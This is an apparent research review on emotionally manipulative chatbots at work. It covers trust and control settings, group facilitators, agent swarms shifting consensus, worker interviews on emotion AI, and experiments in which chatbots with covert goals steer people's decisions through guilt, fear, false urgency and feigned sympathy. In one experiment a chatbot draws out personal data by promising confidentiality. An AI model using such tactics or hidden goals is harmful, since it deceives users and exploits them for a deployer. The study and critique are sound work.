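Benke, Gnewuch and Maedche (2022) tested how different levels of control over a chatbot affect its users in *Understanding the impact of control levels over emotion-aware chatbots*. Greater control increased people's autonomy and their trust in the chatbot without significantly increasing their cognitive effort. This answers one practical objection, that users would find more settings a burden.

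The added trust may not be good for users. In Benke's design paper, trust matters mainly because people won't accept or use a system they distrust, and a vendor benefits from that acceptance whether or not the chatbot deserves it. Users are right to trust a chatbot more if a switch actually stops it from collecting emotional data. But the extra trust has no basis if the settings only change when the chatbot speaks and how it looks, while its instructions and records stay the same. A deployer with bad intentions would have a strong reason to provide settings of that kind.

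Trust protects people only if it falls when a system starts working against them. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 25 three-person teams of students played a trivia game with an AI assistant, without being told that it was adversarial. The assistant lowered their scores by exploiting their trust. Players trusted it less as they saw it fail. However, the game revealed the correct answer after every round, and the assistant harmed teams through wrong answers rather than emotional pressure.

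In a work team, nobody tells Ana at the end of the day whether a comforting message served her or her employer, so her trust could last long after it stopped being deserved. An experiment could test whether control helps people discover a chatbot's hidden aim by comparing honest chatbots with ones that have such an aim, and giving users different amounts of control over each. Without such an experiment, I would not count higher trust as a safeguard.

 

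### Language models as facilitators

Language models have removed most of the technical limits of the early prototypes, since they can follow an argument and write a message to fit it. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) presents one such system, tAIfa, a Slack agent that gives individuals and teams feedback on matters such as how evenly members participate and how closely their writing styles match. People who received its feedback reported more efficiency and satisfaction than a control group, and were more willing to work with the same team again.

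The strongest evidence that a chatbot can change a group's decision comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three strangers discussed by text which of three candidates to hire. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups usually do this badly because they keep discussing the facts everyone already has.

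Whenever someone wrote a message, GPT-5 scored three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that intervention and the system sent it. Some groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody, while in others each member had a private one. GPT-5 wasn't told which candidate was best.

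Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With one, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the figure was the same for private and public messages. Someone may therefore be able to change a team's decision through private messages alone. The two types of message seem to have worked somewhat differently. Groups that received public messages revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator (2.3 on average, against 1.7), while groups that received private messages repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without one.

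Part of the improvement may come from a push towards agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. More agreement helped in this task because the groups had the information they needed. A tool that helps groups agree would be just as useful to someone who wanted them to agree on the wrong answer.

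The facilitator in this experiment had no favourite candidate and did not set out to manage anyone's mood, but a deployer could make it favour one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that designers of a group chatbot must decide when it speaks and to whom, as well as what it says. If a manager preferred one candidate, the chatbot could raise objections only to the other two and encourage quiet members only when they seemed likely to support the favourite. Every message would look like good facilitation, and an auditor would have to compare many discussions to see the bias. Córdova and colleagues did not test this, so how well it would work is unknown.

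### Changing the mood of a group

Two studies from 2025 came closer to studying mood by giving an AI teammate a personality. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared human-only groups with groups that included either a supportive or a contrarian AI. It measured psychological safety, which is people's sense that they can speak up in a group without suffering for it. Members of groups with the contrarian AI felt less safe and less satisfied than members of human-only groups. If each of them were paired with each member of the human-only groups, the share of pairs in which the human-only member felt safer would be about 41 percentage points larger than the share in which that member felt less safe. The supportive AI did not raise safety above the level of the human-only groups.

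*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which studied AI personas that people failed to detect, also found a difference in psychological safety between supportive and contrarian versions in every task. Making a group feel worse seems easier than making it feel better. A supportive chatbot might do little to make a team happier, but an employer who wanted fewer objections could perhaps discourage them by adding a disagreeable chatbot posing as a colleague.

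The facilitators in the hiring experiment also argued against the group, and those groups decided better, so disagreement isn't bad in itself. An occasional objection from an acknowledged facilitator is probably easier to accept than steady opposition from an apparent teammate. The comparison also suggests that researchers should measure a group's comfort and the quality of its decisions separately.

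A mood can also reach people who never use the chatbot. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants worked with ChatGPT and then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had admitted overlooking a required test in a product rollout. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor performance expressed more negative emotion than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (average scores of 2.21 and 1.38). This comparison doesn't show whether blame made the emails harsher or praise made them kinder. The participants also introduced the emotion themselves, so a chatbot designed to irritate a manager might have a different effect.

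*Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Barsade, who found that group members "catch each other's moods" and that negative moods amplify conflict. In principle, then, a chatbot could affect a whole team by upsetting one member in private. According to the paper, existing systems are still far from being able to adaptively manage the emotions of a whole group, and most of the work it describes on predicting and controlling how emotions spread consists of simulations.

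### Several agents in one group

Some teams may soon share a chat with several AI agents, and the number of agents matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 members, of whom 0 to 18 were language-model agents. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in random pairs. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, a group could settle on a common description.

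Groups with three agents ended with 8% stronger agreement than all-human groups. With eight agents, agreement was 23% weaker than in all-human groups, and with twelve it was 14.5% weaker. Agreement recovered with 18 agents, but the humans in those groups had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups with few agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many listed triangles and squares.

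The agents influenced people without having to persuade them. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed their descriptions less than the humans did. As people adjusted a little to each partner, their descriptions therefore became more like the agents'. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model, it had less influence, which suggests that more capable models could have more, though two models are limited evidence.

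The task had no emotional content and no stakes, and only six people took part in a group with 18 agents. A team arguing about a launch date has reasons and interests that would slow such a drift. Still, an employer could fill a channel with agents that all sound relaxed about the launch, and a worried engineer might conclude that she is the only one who sees a problem, even if no single message was manipulative.

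People resist this to some extent. In groups with up to twelve agents, participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity suppresses this protective tendency, which is a good argument for labelling agents in a team's chat. Labels may protect people less where agents are in the majority. With 18 agents, participants were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI than from those they thought were human, even though they were less happy with the group's final description.

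## What experts, workers and users report

None of the team trials tested deliberate emotional manipulation, so most of what is known about it in the workplace comes from people's own accounts. *Ethical Challenges for Human-Agent Interaction in Virtual Collaboration at Work* (Hofeditz, Mirbabaie and Ortmann, 2024) reports interviews with 15 researchers about the ethical problems of adding chatbots to teams. Hofeditz had also led the ELSA experiment.

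The 15 experts worked in ethics, collaboration or computer science. Nine were in Germany and the rest in Austria, Norway, the United States and Australia. The interviews lasted 51 minutes on average and followed a widely used set of five ethical principles. Hofeditz and colleagues sorted 1,013 passages from them into categories. A second person repeated the sorting for three of the transcripts, and the two sets of results agreed with a kappa of 0.605 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This level of agreement is respectable, but the two sorters still disagreed fairly often, so the number of experts on each side of a question is approximate.

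The experts discussed workplace chatbots in general, including ones that only schedule meetings. Ethicists were less willing to take part than the other experts, partly because they felt unfamiliar with the technology. No employees or managers took part.

Two professors of business information systems gave the most relevant warnings. One said that someone could use the data a chatbot collects to manipulate team members. The other said that people could use it to outmanoeuvre their colleagues. The second warning is easy to overlook because discussions of workplace surveillance usually focus on misuse by employers. For example, a colleague who knew from the chatbot's records which subject upsets Ana could bring it up just before the team votes on her proposal. Hofeditz and colleagues report both warnings in a single sentence without an example, so the warnings show that informed people consider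 such misuse possible, but not that it has happened.

### Where the experts disagreed

Two experts thought chatbots would isolate team members by making them talk to each other less. Four saw no such risk, because they didn't think a chatbot could take over work that involves much social interaction. A third view was that politeness could lead to isolation. Someone who has already bothered a colleague four times that day might ask the chatbot instead, and the colleague would gradually lose their place in the team. Isolation would also make it harder for team members to discover that a chatbot was sending them conflicting private messages.

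Four of the 15 experts expected teams to become dependent on chatbots. Two feared that people would lose skills, while two others thought people would be free to do other things. They meant dependence on a useful tool, not the emotional dependence that worries critics of companion chatbots.

Six experts considered the existing data protection rules sufficient, and two wanted to extend them. One of the six also said that organisations often lack the capacity or knowledge to keep their data secure. This expert's two opinions are compatible, since adequate rules can still fail to protect people when an organisation can't carry them out.

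The experts agreed more about responsibility. None blamed the chatbot itself. Most held the company responsible, or the managers who had decided to use the system, and three named the producer. They blamed programmers only for errors or deliberately unethical designs, and users only for misconduct or ignoring crucial information. By these standards, Ana's employer is responsible for the guilt messages, and the colleague who exploits her record is responsible for doing so. The standards are harder to apply when a chatbot learns exploitative behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

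### Which guidelines would hinder manipulation

Hofeditz and colleagues derived 14 guidelines from the interviews and earlier literature. None forbids manipulation or limits what a chatbot may try to get people to do, but some would still make manipulation harder. The table applies them to the guilt messages that Ana's employer secretly ordered.

| Guideline | Would it hinder the guilt messages? |
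|---|---|
| Store only data that teamwork requires | Partly, by keeping less on file about what upsets Ana |
| Tell users which data the chatbot collects and why (two guidelines, one of which also covers how it reaches decisions) | Yes, if the explanation includes the employer's instructions |
| Give users or the team the highest level of control | Yes, if they can see and change the instructions |
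| Leave the final decision to a human | No |
| Name an accountable administrator, and an accountable programmer and designer (two guidelines) | Partly, by giving Ana someone to complain to |
| Tell users that they are talking to a chatbot | No, because Ana already knows |
| Ask for informed consent repeatedly | Only if she can refuse safely |
| Have team leaders check for threats to solidarity | Only if the leader isn't involved |
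| Have the chatbot suggest meetings in person | Partly, because colleagues could compare messages |
| Train data protection staff, give team members similar knowledge of the chatbot, and write rules for each use (three guidelines) | Only indirectly |

Leaving the final decision to a human is a strong safeguard against a chatbot that assigns overtime by itself, but it does nothing about manipulation, which works by influencing what the human decides. For example, Ana still makes the final decision when a chatbot manipulates her into agreeing to stay late.

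An employer could get around the limit on data by arguing that stress is directly related to teamwork. A chatbot can also respond to the anxiety in Ana's latest message without storing anything. The limit would be more effective against the scheming colleague, who needs a record to search.

Transparency and control look most useful, but both rely on the employer's honesty. One expert pointed out that employees can't check what a company stores or who processes it. Another said people have become numb to data notices and accept them without reading them. A third suggested letting each team design its own chatbot. The employer would then no longer control the chatbot's instructions, though a majority of the team could still use it against an unpopular member.

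### Workers whose employers read their emotions

Some employees already work with software that assesses their feelings. A University of Michigan article on emotion recognition at work describes CallFinder, which analyses the emotions of customers and agents during calls. Tech Brew reports that such monitoring is spreading to more white-collar jobs.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 US workers in 2021. Six knew their employers used emotion recognition, and three of those worked in customer service. The other nine imagined that the monitoring they were already under, such as security cameras, could also detect their feelings.

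Several workers described the effort of showing the "right" emotion. Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means producing or suppressing feelings because the job demands it. One customer service worker said that software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not perky enough on a call. She found the monitoring exhausting. A teacher whose software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons controlled both to keep it from inferring stress and to hide her disagreement with an automated lesson plan.

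The teacher was therefore acting partly to satisfy her employer and partly to keep her feelings private. If many workers do this, the software's readings will depend less on how they feel and more on how well they act. The effort strains them either way. Roemmich and colleagues similarly argue that the harms don't depend on how accurately the software recognises emotions.

The same teacher gave the account closest to emotional exploitation. She said her employer used the emotion data to tell teachers how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired. Roemmich and colleagues describe this as emotional manipulation. It seems closer to coercion, since the employer stated its demand and threat openly. The data still helped the employer identify whom to pressure.

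Consent did little to protect these workers. Only one of the six said his employer had asked for it. He said everyone in his call centre felt obliged to sign because their jobs depended on it, and a colleague who didn't want to sign had to leave. A healthcare aide said a pregnant colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy after her employer complained that she wasn't warm enough with patients. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left.

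These are second-hand accounts about colleagues, and 15 interviews can't show how common such treatment is. The software also wasn't a chatbot. A chatbot built on a language model could go further by sending the prompt to smile more as a friendly private message and adjusting it to what had worked on that employee before.

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers added 106 participants who were people of colour, members of gender minorities or people with experience of mental illness.

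Participants most often feared losing privacy (50.9%). A third (33.4%) feared unjust decisions about jobs, such as dismissals or refused promotions, and 8.1% thought that monitoring would make them work worse. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, but 30.6% thought emotion recognition could help employers notice and support people with health problems, 15.9% hoped for earlier diagnosis, and 10.9% named safety at work as a benefit. Some participants expected to fake the emotions their employer wanted, and others expected to quit.

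Before writing their answers, participants had rated scenarios covering 14 purposes, many of them beneficial, such as diagnosing mental illness early. The scenarios suggested benefits but no risks, so the answers may overstate how favourable people are. The percentages also count only people who raised a point unprompted. Many more would probably say they feared unjust dismissal if asked directly.

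People mainly feared disclosure, as when the chatbot reported Ana's anxiety to her manager. Manipulation does not appear in the researchers' breakdown of the harms participants feared. Participants may consider manipulation less likely, or they may find it harder to imagine. Most people can picture a manager reading a report about them, but a message that subtly plays on their guilt would look like any other message.

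Workers are much keener on emotional abilities in tools they use themselves. For *Affective Conversational Agents*, Hernandez, Suh and colleagues (2023) surveyed 745 employees of a large US technology company about 32 possible uses of chatbots. Some 84% wanted at least one emotional ability in a chatbot that helped them write emails, and about half wanted one in a chatbot that helped them code. On average across all the uses, 66% wanted the chatbot to perceive their emotions and 62% wanted it to respond to them, but only 35% wanted it to simulate emotions of its own.

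When Hernandez and colleagues asked for the worst uses of emotion-aware chatbots, 5.8% of respondents named marketing or customer service because of possible manipulation. Far more (32.5%) named tasks that require objectivity. This is early evidence, since more than half the respondents had less than six months' experience with chatbots. Most were men, and most worked in software development, so they may be more comfortable with the technology than Corvite's participants.

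Another likely reason for the difference is whom the chatbot serves. Software serves you when it detects your irritation and softens your email, but not when it reports that irritation to your manager, and a team chatbot can do both at once.

### What empathy gets people to disclose

A chatbot can exploit only what it knows about someone, and people share a great deal with chatbots that seem sympathetic. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US users, whom they began recruiting in June 2025. They didn't mention privacy in their advertisements, to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about it.

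Participants described five parts of empathy: understanding someone, sharing their feelings, caring about them, expressing support, and helping. Most believed chatbots could not share feelings or care, but almost all said they disclosed more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some talked about grief or trauma, and one told ChatGPT about a difficult client at work. They opened up because the chatbot remembered what they had said, encouraged them, or identified reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned.

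Reminders that a chatbot is a machine could make some people more careful and others less, which weakens the case for relying on them. One participant found it easier to confide in ChatGPT because it was a program, so there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Another said she would talk less about her trauma if the chatbot seemed robotic.

Empathy also gave some users a false sense of security. One participant assumed that the makers of a chatbot designed for empathy would be more careful with his data than the makers of ChatGPT. A dishonest company could exploit this assumption by advertising its chatbot as caring. Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy during these conversations, though a few avoided voice chats because they found it easier to get carried away when speaking.

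Cao and colleagues' study can't show how much empathy increases disclosure, because it included only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot and had no comparison group. Disclosure could also increase empathy, since someone who confides a loss will get a more sympathetic reply than someone who asks for a recipe. However, Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, so empathy probably has some effect.

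*User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) uses a classification by the legal scholar Daniel Solove that includes "decisional interference". The paper applies the term to manipulation that leads a person to disclose personal information. This is a privacy version of process harm, because getting someone to reveal a secret can be wrong even if the secret never leaks.

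### The manipulation people notice

A few of Cao's participants said a chatbot had tried to manipulate them. It had failed at a task and then expressed sympathy for their frustration without fixing the problem. One said this made her less open.

These chatbots were probably just clumsy. It showed when they offered sympathy to users who wanted a working answer. When the sympathy was well timed, participants called it understanding and told the chatbot more. A skilled manipulator would aim for that reaction, so its victims would likely describe it as helpful.

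Surveys and interviews can't measure how often manipulation happens, because users can miss it or see it where there is none. Suppose a chatbot exploits the loneliness of 100 users to sell them a subscription, and 20 notice. A survey that asked whether the chatbot had manipulated them would miss the other 80. It might also count users who mistook a clumsy apology for a trick, so the result could be too high or too low. The 5.8% in Hernandez's survey counts people who named a worry, so it is not a rate of manipulation.

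Reports are more useful for identifying problems to investigate. The teacher knew that her employer had used emotion data to tell her how to feel, which an outsider would not have learned from the software's brochure. People also know best whether monitoring exhausts them or makes them afraid to complain. They are much less reliable about what caused their decisions, particularly when someone has tried to hide the cause.

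### Does emotional use come before problematic use?

Following people over time could show whether emotional reliance on chatbots leads to problems. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 US adults in August 2025 who had taken part in an experiment on chatbots a year earlier. They define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life, and they measured it with ten questions, each scored from 1 to 5.

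In 2024 the participants had rated four motives for using AI, which were escaping problems, companionship, entertainment, and getting things done. Stronger motives of every kind were associated with more problematic use a year later. People one standard deviation above average in overall motivation scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale. Those with any wish for escape scored about half a point higher than those with none, and the difference was similar for companionship.

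Suh and colleagues then compared two possible explanations for the link between motives and problems: how often people used AI, and how far they used it for emotional purposes (to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties). Emotional purposes accounted for much more of the link (standardised indirect effect 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.44) than frequency did (0.10, 0.04 to 0.16). This held even for people who had mainly wanted to get things done.

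The study by Suh and colleagues doesn't show that emotional use comes before problematic use, because they asked about both only in 2025, in the same survey. Someone who already can't stay away from a chatbot might start bringing their feelings to it. The most motivated people may also have already had problems in 2024.

Part of the link may also come from the questions themselves. The scale that Suh and colleagues adapted treats turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so people who say they use AI to manage their feelings will almost automatically score higher on such a question.

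Few participants had serious problems. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3. The 35 people who dropped out were more impulsive than those who stayed and more likely to have had a mental-health condition (74% against 47%), so some of the people most at risk may be missing from the results.

In the original experiment, a more direct test, researchers in 2024 asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, problematic use did not differ significantly between the 69 people remaining in the chatbot group and the 45 remaining in the comparison group. This counts against the idea that a few weeks of emotional conversation are enough to cause lasting trouble. But five weeks is short, and a moderate effect could go undetected in groups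 this small. People asked to use a chatbot may also differ from those who turn to one because they are lonely.

Suh and colleagues also didn't examine what the chatbots said, so their results can't show whether a user came to rely on an honest chatbot or on one that used guilt to stop them leaving.

They recommend that designers watch for a gradual shift towards emotional use, which a company can infer from its chat records. A responsible company could use this information to offer help or encourage breaks, but a company that earns money from long conversations could use it to find the customers who would be easiest to keep.

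## Experiments with chatbots told to influence people

Experiments can show whether a chatbot changed people's decisions, which surveys and interviews can't. Researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot told to influence them and others to a different chatbot or none, then compare what the groups believe and do. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 report such experiments on more than 12,000 people in total.

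### Nine studies at Google DeepMind

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published by far the largest set of these experiments, with 10,101 participants. They ran nine studies to test Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company. Public policy, finance and health each had a separate study in each country: the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they might say how much they supported police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had worse side effects.

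The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot with a covert goal (to move the participant towards one side) and instructions to use particular manipulative cues;
- a chatbot with a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, which the researchers told not to deceive anyone or make up information;
- a set of cards to read, with no AI, whose arguments favoured one side.

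People in the chatbot conditions exchanged at least five messages with it. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

Akbulut and colleagues measured changes of belief in two ways. For participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the side that the chatbot or cards favoured, they checked whether the belief strengthened by at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For participants who leaned the other way, they checked whether the belief crossed the midpoint.

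They also gave participants two chances to act. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to talk to an adviser. For the other, which cost money, participants could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.

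The eight manipulative cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around a person, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model read the chatbot's replies and marked any cues.

### How often the chatbot manipulated, and how often it succeeded

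When told to use the cues, Gemini put at least one in 30.3% of its replies. When it was given only a covert goal, it did so in 8.8%. A deployer can therefore get some manipulation without asking for it, by giving a chatbot a goal that it must hide from the user.

These figures come only from the policy studies, because the researchers checked the marking only on that subject. The marking model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the difference between them is large.

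When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to language models playing the participants, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. When Gemini's only task was to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%, which suggests that the covert goal caused most of the unrequested cues. The higher rates also suggest that tests with simulated people can be misleading, since the chatbot may behave quite differently with real users.

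The table shows the share of participants who changed their belief or took each action, calculated from the combined published counts from the three countries.

| Measure | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief reversed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: willing to sign petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
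| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: preference reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

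Both chatbots beat the cards by a statistically significant margin on every policy measure except donations and every finance measure except asking for an adviser. But the instruction to use cues made a significant difference on only one of those six measures, strengthening more people's investment preferences.

For health, by contrast, the chatbot told to use cues reversed more preferences than the other chatbot or the cards did. The other chatbot, which had only a covert goal, strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on what people did.

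Two things probably explain why the chatbots did poorly on health. Participants found them repetitive and not very knowledgeable about the subject, perhaps because Gemini's safety training makes it cautious about health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with cards is that a chatbot can answer questions and explain how a fund works, which a card can't, so part of its advantage may come from ordinary, reasonable persuasion. No participant talked to a chatbot meant only to help. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and don't claim that manipulation caused every change.

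The difference between the two chatbots better shows what the extra cues achieved. In the policy studies, it was at most about four percentage points. Participants in those studies also rated the two chatbots equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5), although one used cues more than three times as often.

Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health but more likely to act, so a company can't assume that a test of beliefs in the UK predicts what users will do in India.

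### Whether guilt and fear worked

The cues Gemini used most included appealing to guilt, appealing to fear and maligning an outside group. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the chatbot wanted in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

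These correlations don't establish that guilt backfires, because the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct the correlations for the number they tested, so some may be due to chance. They had to revise an earlier version after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A proper test would randomly choose which participants receive appeals to guilt.

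Participants also had little reason to feel guilty. They owed nothing to a chatbot they had just met, and no colleague would suffer if they opposed a railway. Ana has both a boss and a teammate to feel guilty about. The experiments therefore don't show that her employer's guilt messages would fail, but they also provide no evidence that the messages would work.

The results show why testers need to measure how often a chatbot uses cues separately from how well those cues work. The chatbot told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but the two changed opinions on policy almost equally. Cue counts measure process harm and changed opinions measure something close to outcome harm, so testers can't substitute one for the other. A chatbot can also change minds without using any of the eight cues, for instance by mentioning only the facts that suit its goal.

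### Hidden goals in decisions about money and feelings

Using an honest chatbot as the comparison can better isolate the effect of a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The first was neutral and was meant to benefit the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

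Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes online. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, someone facing an emotional problem could tackle it constructively, withdraw, vent or blame herself. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

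In the emotional situations, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. In the financial situations, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The difference between the two chatbots is more than 26 percentage points either way. Some of these shifts were by people who had already preferred a harmful option and switched to another.

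The neutral chatbot also moved 31.7% of financial decisions towards the best option, compared with 5.3% for the chatbot with only a hidden goal. Someone who takes advice from a manipulative chatbot therefore also misses the help an honest one would have given.

Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option (59.6% in financial situations and 41.5% in emotional ones). Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, which slightly overstates the result because both manipulative versions also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider that person's emotions and weaknesses before replying. The result suggests that a capable model doesn't need to be taught the tactics, but it doesn't show what a model would do with only a goal.

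The version with the list used guilt in only 5.1% of its replies about emotional situations, and made people feel good in 45.8%. Between 75.6% and 86.8% of participants found the manipulative versions helpful. This fits the interviews, in which users mistook well-timed sympathy for understanding.

Among participants who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those using the chatbot with the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the version without the list and none for the neutral one. The extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either manipulative version. More participants may have noticed signs but not written about them.

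### Drawing out personal information

The users who told interviewers that they confided more in empathetic chatbots had no other chatbot to compare them with. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) compared four types of chatbot by randomly assigning 502 people among them. An ordinary chatbot had no special instructions. A direct one asked for personal information at every turn. A helpful one answered the user's question before asking for personal information. A sympathetic one also offered emotional support, told short stories about people with similar experiences, and promised confidentiality.

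The sympathetic chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one but significantly less than the direct and helpful ones. The paper's abstract describes social strategies like sympathy as "the most effective", which is true only if effectiveness includes keeping people at ease.

Participants trusted the sympathetic chatbot as much as the ordinary one and saw less privacy risk in it than in the direct and helpful chatbots, which also asked for information. Nobody who talked to the sympathetic chatbot reported discomfort, but people expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the helpful one. One participant said of the direct version, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Someone who had talked to the sympathetic version compared it to chatting with a friend.

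Participants who felt uneasy lied to protect themselves. Zhan and colleagues checked some participants' answers against the details they had given the recruitment platform and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 involved the direct or helpful chatbot and only four involved the sympathetic one. A thief who wants as many records as possible might therefore prefer blunt questions, but one who wants accurate records or a returning victim would do better with sympathy.

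The experiment doesn't show that sympathy alone caused this trust. The promise of confidentiality may have mattered as much, and the sympathetic chatbot also kept its questions closer to the topic. One participant who wanted career advice was annoyed when a helpful chatbot asked for their name and age. A few people called the sympathetic chatbot's stories inauthentic, but nobody complained about its supportive tone.

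Asking for personal information in conversation worked far better than asking on a form. When the researchers gave people a voluntary form before the chat and promised a more personal experience in return, 24% filled in something. Of those who talked to one of the three chatbots that asked for information, more than 90% disclosed some. Most of it was fairly mild, such as age, hobbies and country. People gave details of their health or income less often.

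These disclosures were real, unlike the purchases in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. The disclosures were harmless because the university kept the data on its own computers and told participants the truth afterwards. A criminal, or a manager who wanted to know about an employee's health, could use a similar chatbot to ask people the same questions and keep the answers.

### Predicting who will change their mind

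If counting manipulative cues is a poor way to judge their effect, software might instead predict the effect directly. Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a prosocial one, or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

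Participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting changes in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Only one of the resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of these methods were developed for film dialogue or courtroom transcripts, so they may have suited advice conversations badly. Still, the result agrees with the DeepMind finding that more cues don't reliably mean more influence.

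Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to read a conversation and predict the person's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models. But even GPT-4o, the most accurate, did only slightly better than guessing that nobody's belief had changed. It was wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for that guess. Adding people's demographics and personality scores helped only one of the four models much.

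A company could use such predictions to find conversations that a person should review, but the predictions are far too rough to show that a chatbot changed a particular person's mind. If they improved, a deployer could misuse them by having a chatbot write several replies, predicting the effect of each and sending the most influential one.

### Showing people the tactics

Some of the same researchers tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US adults asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative messages.

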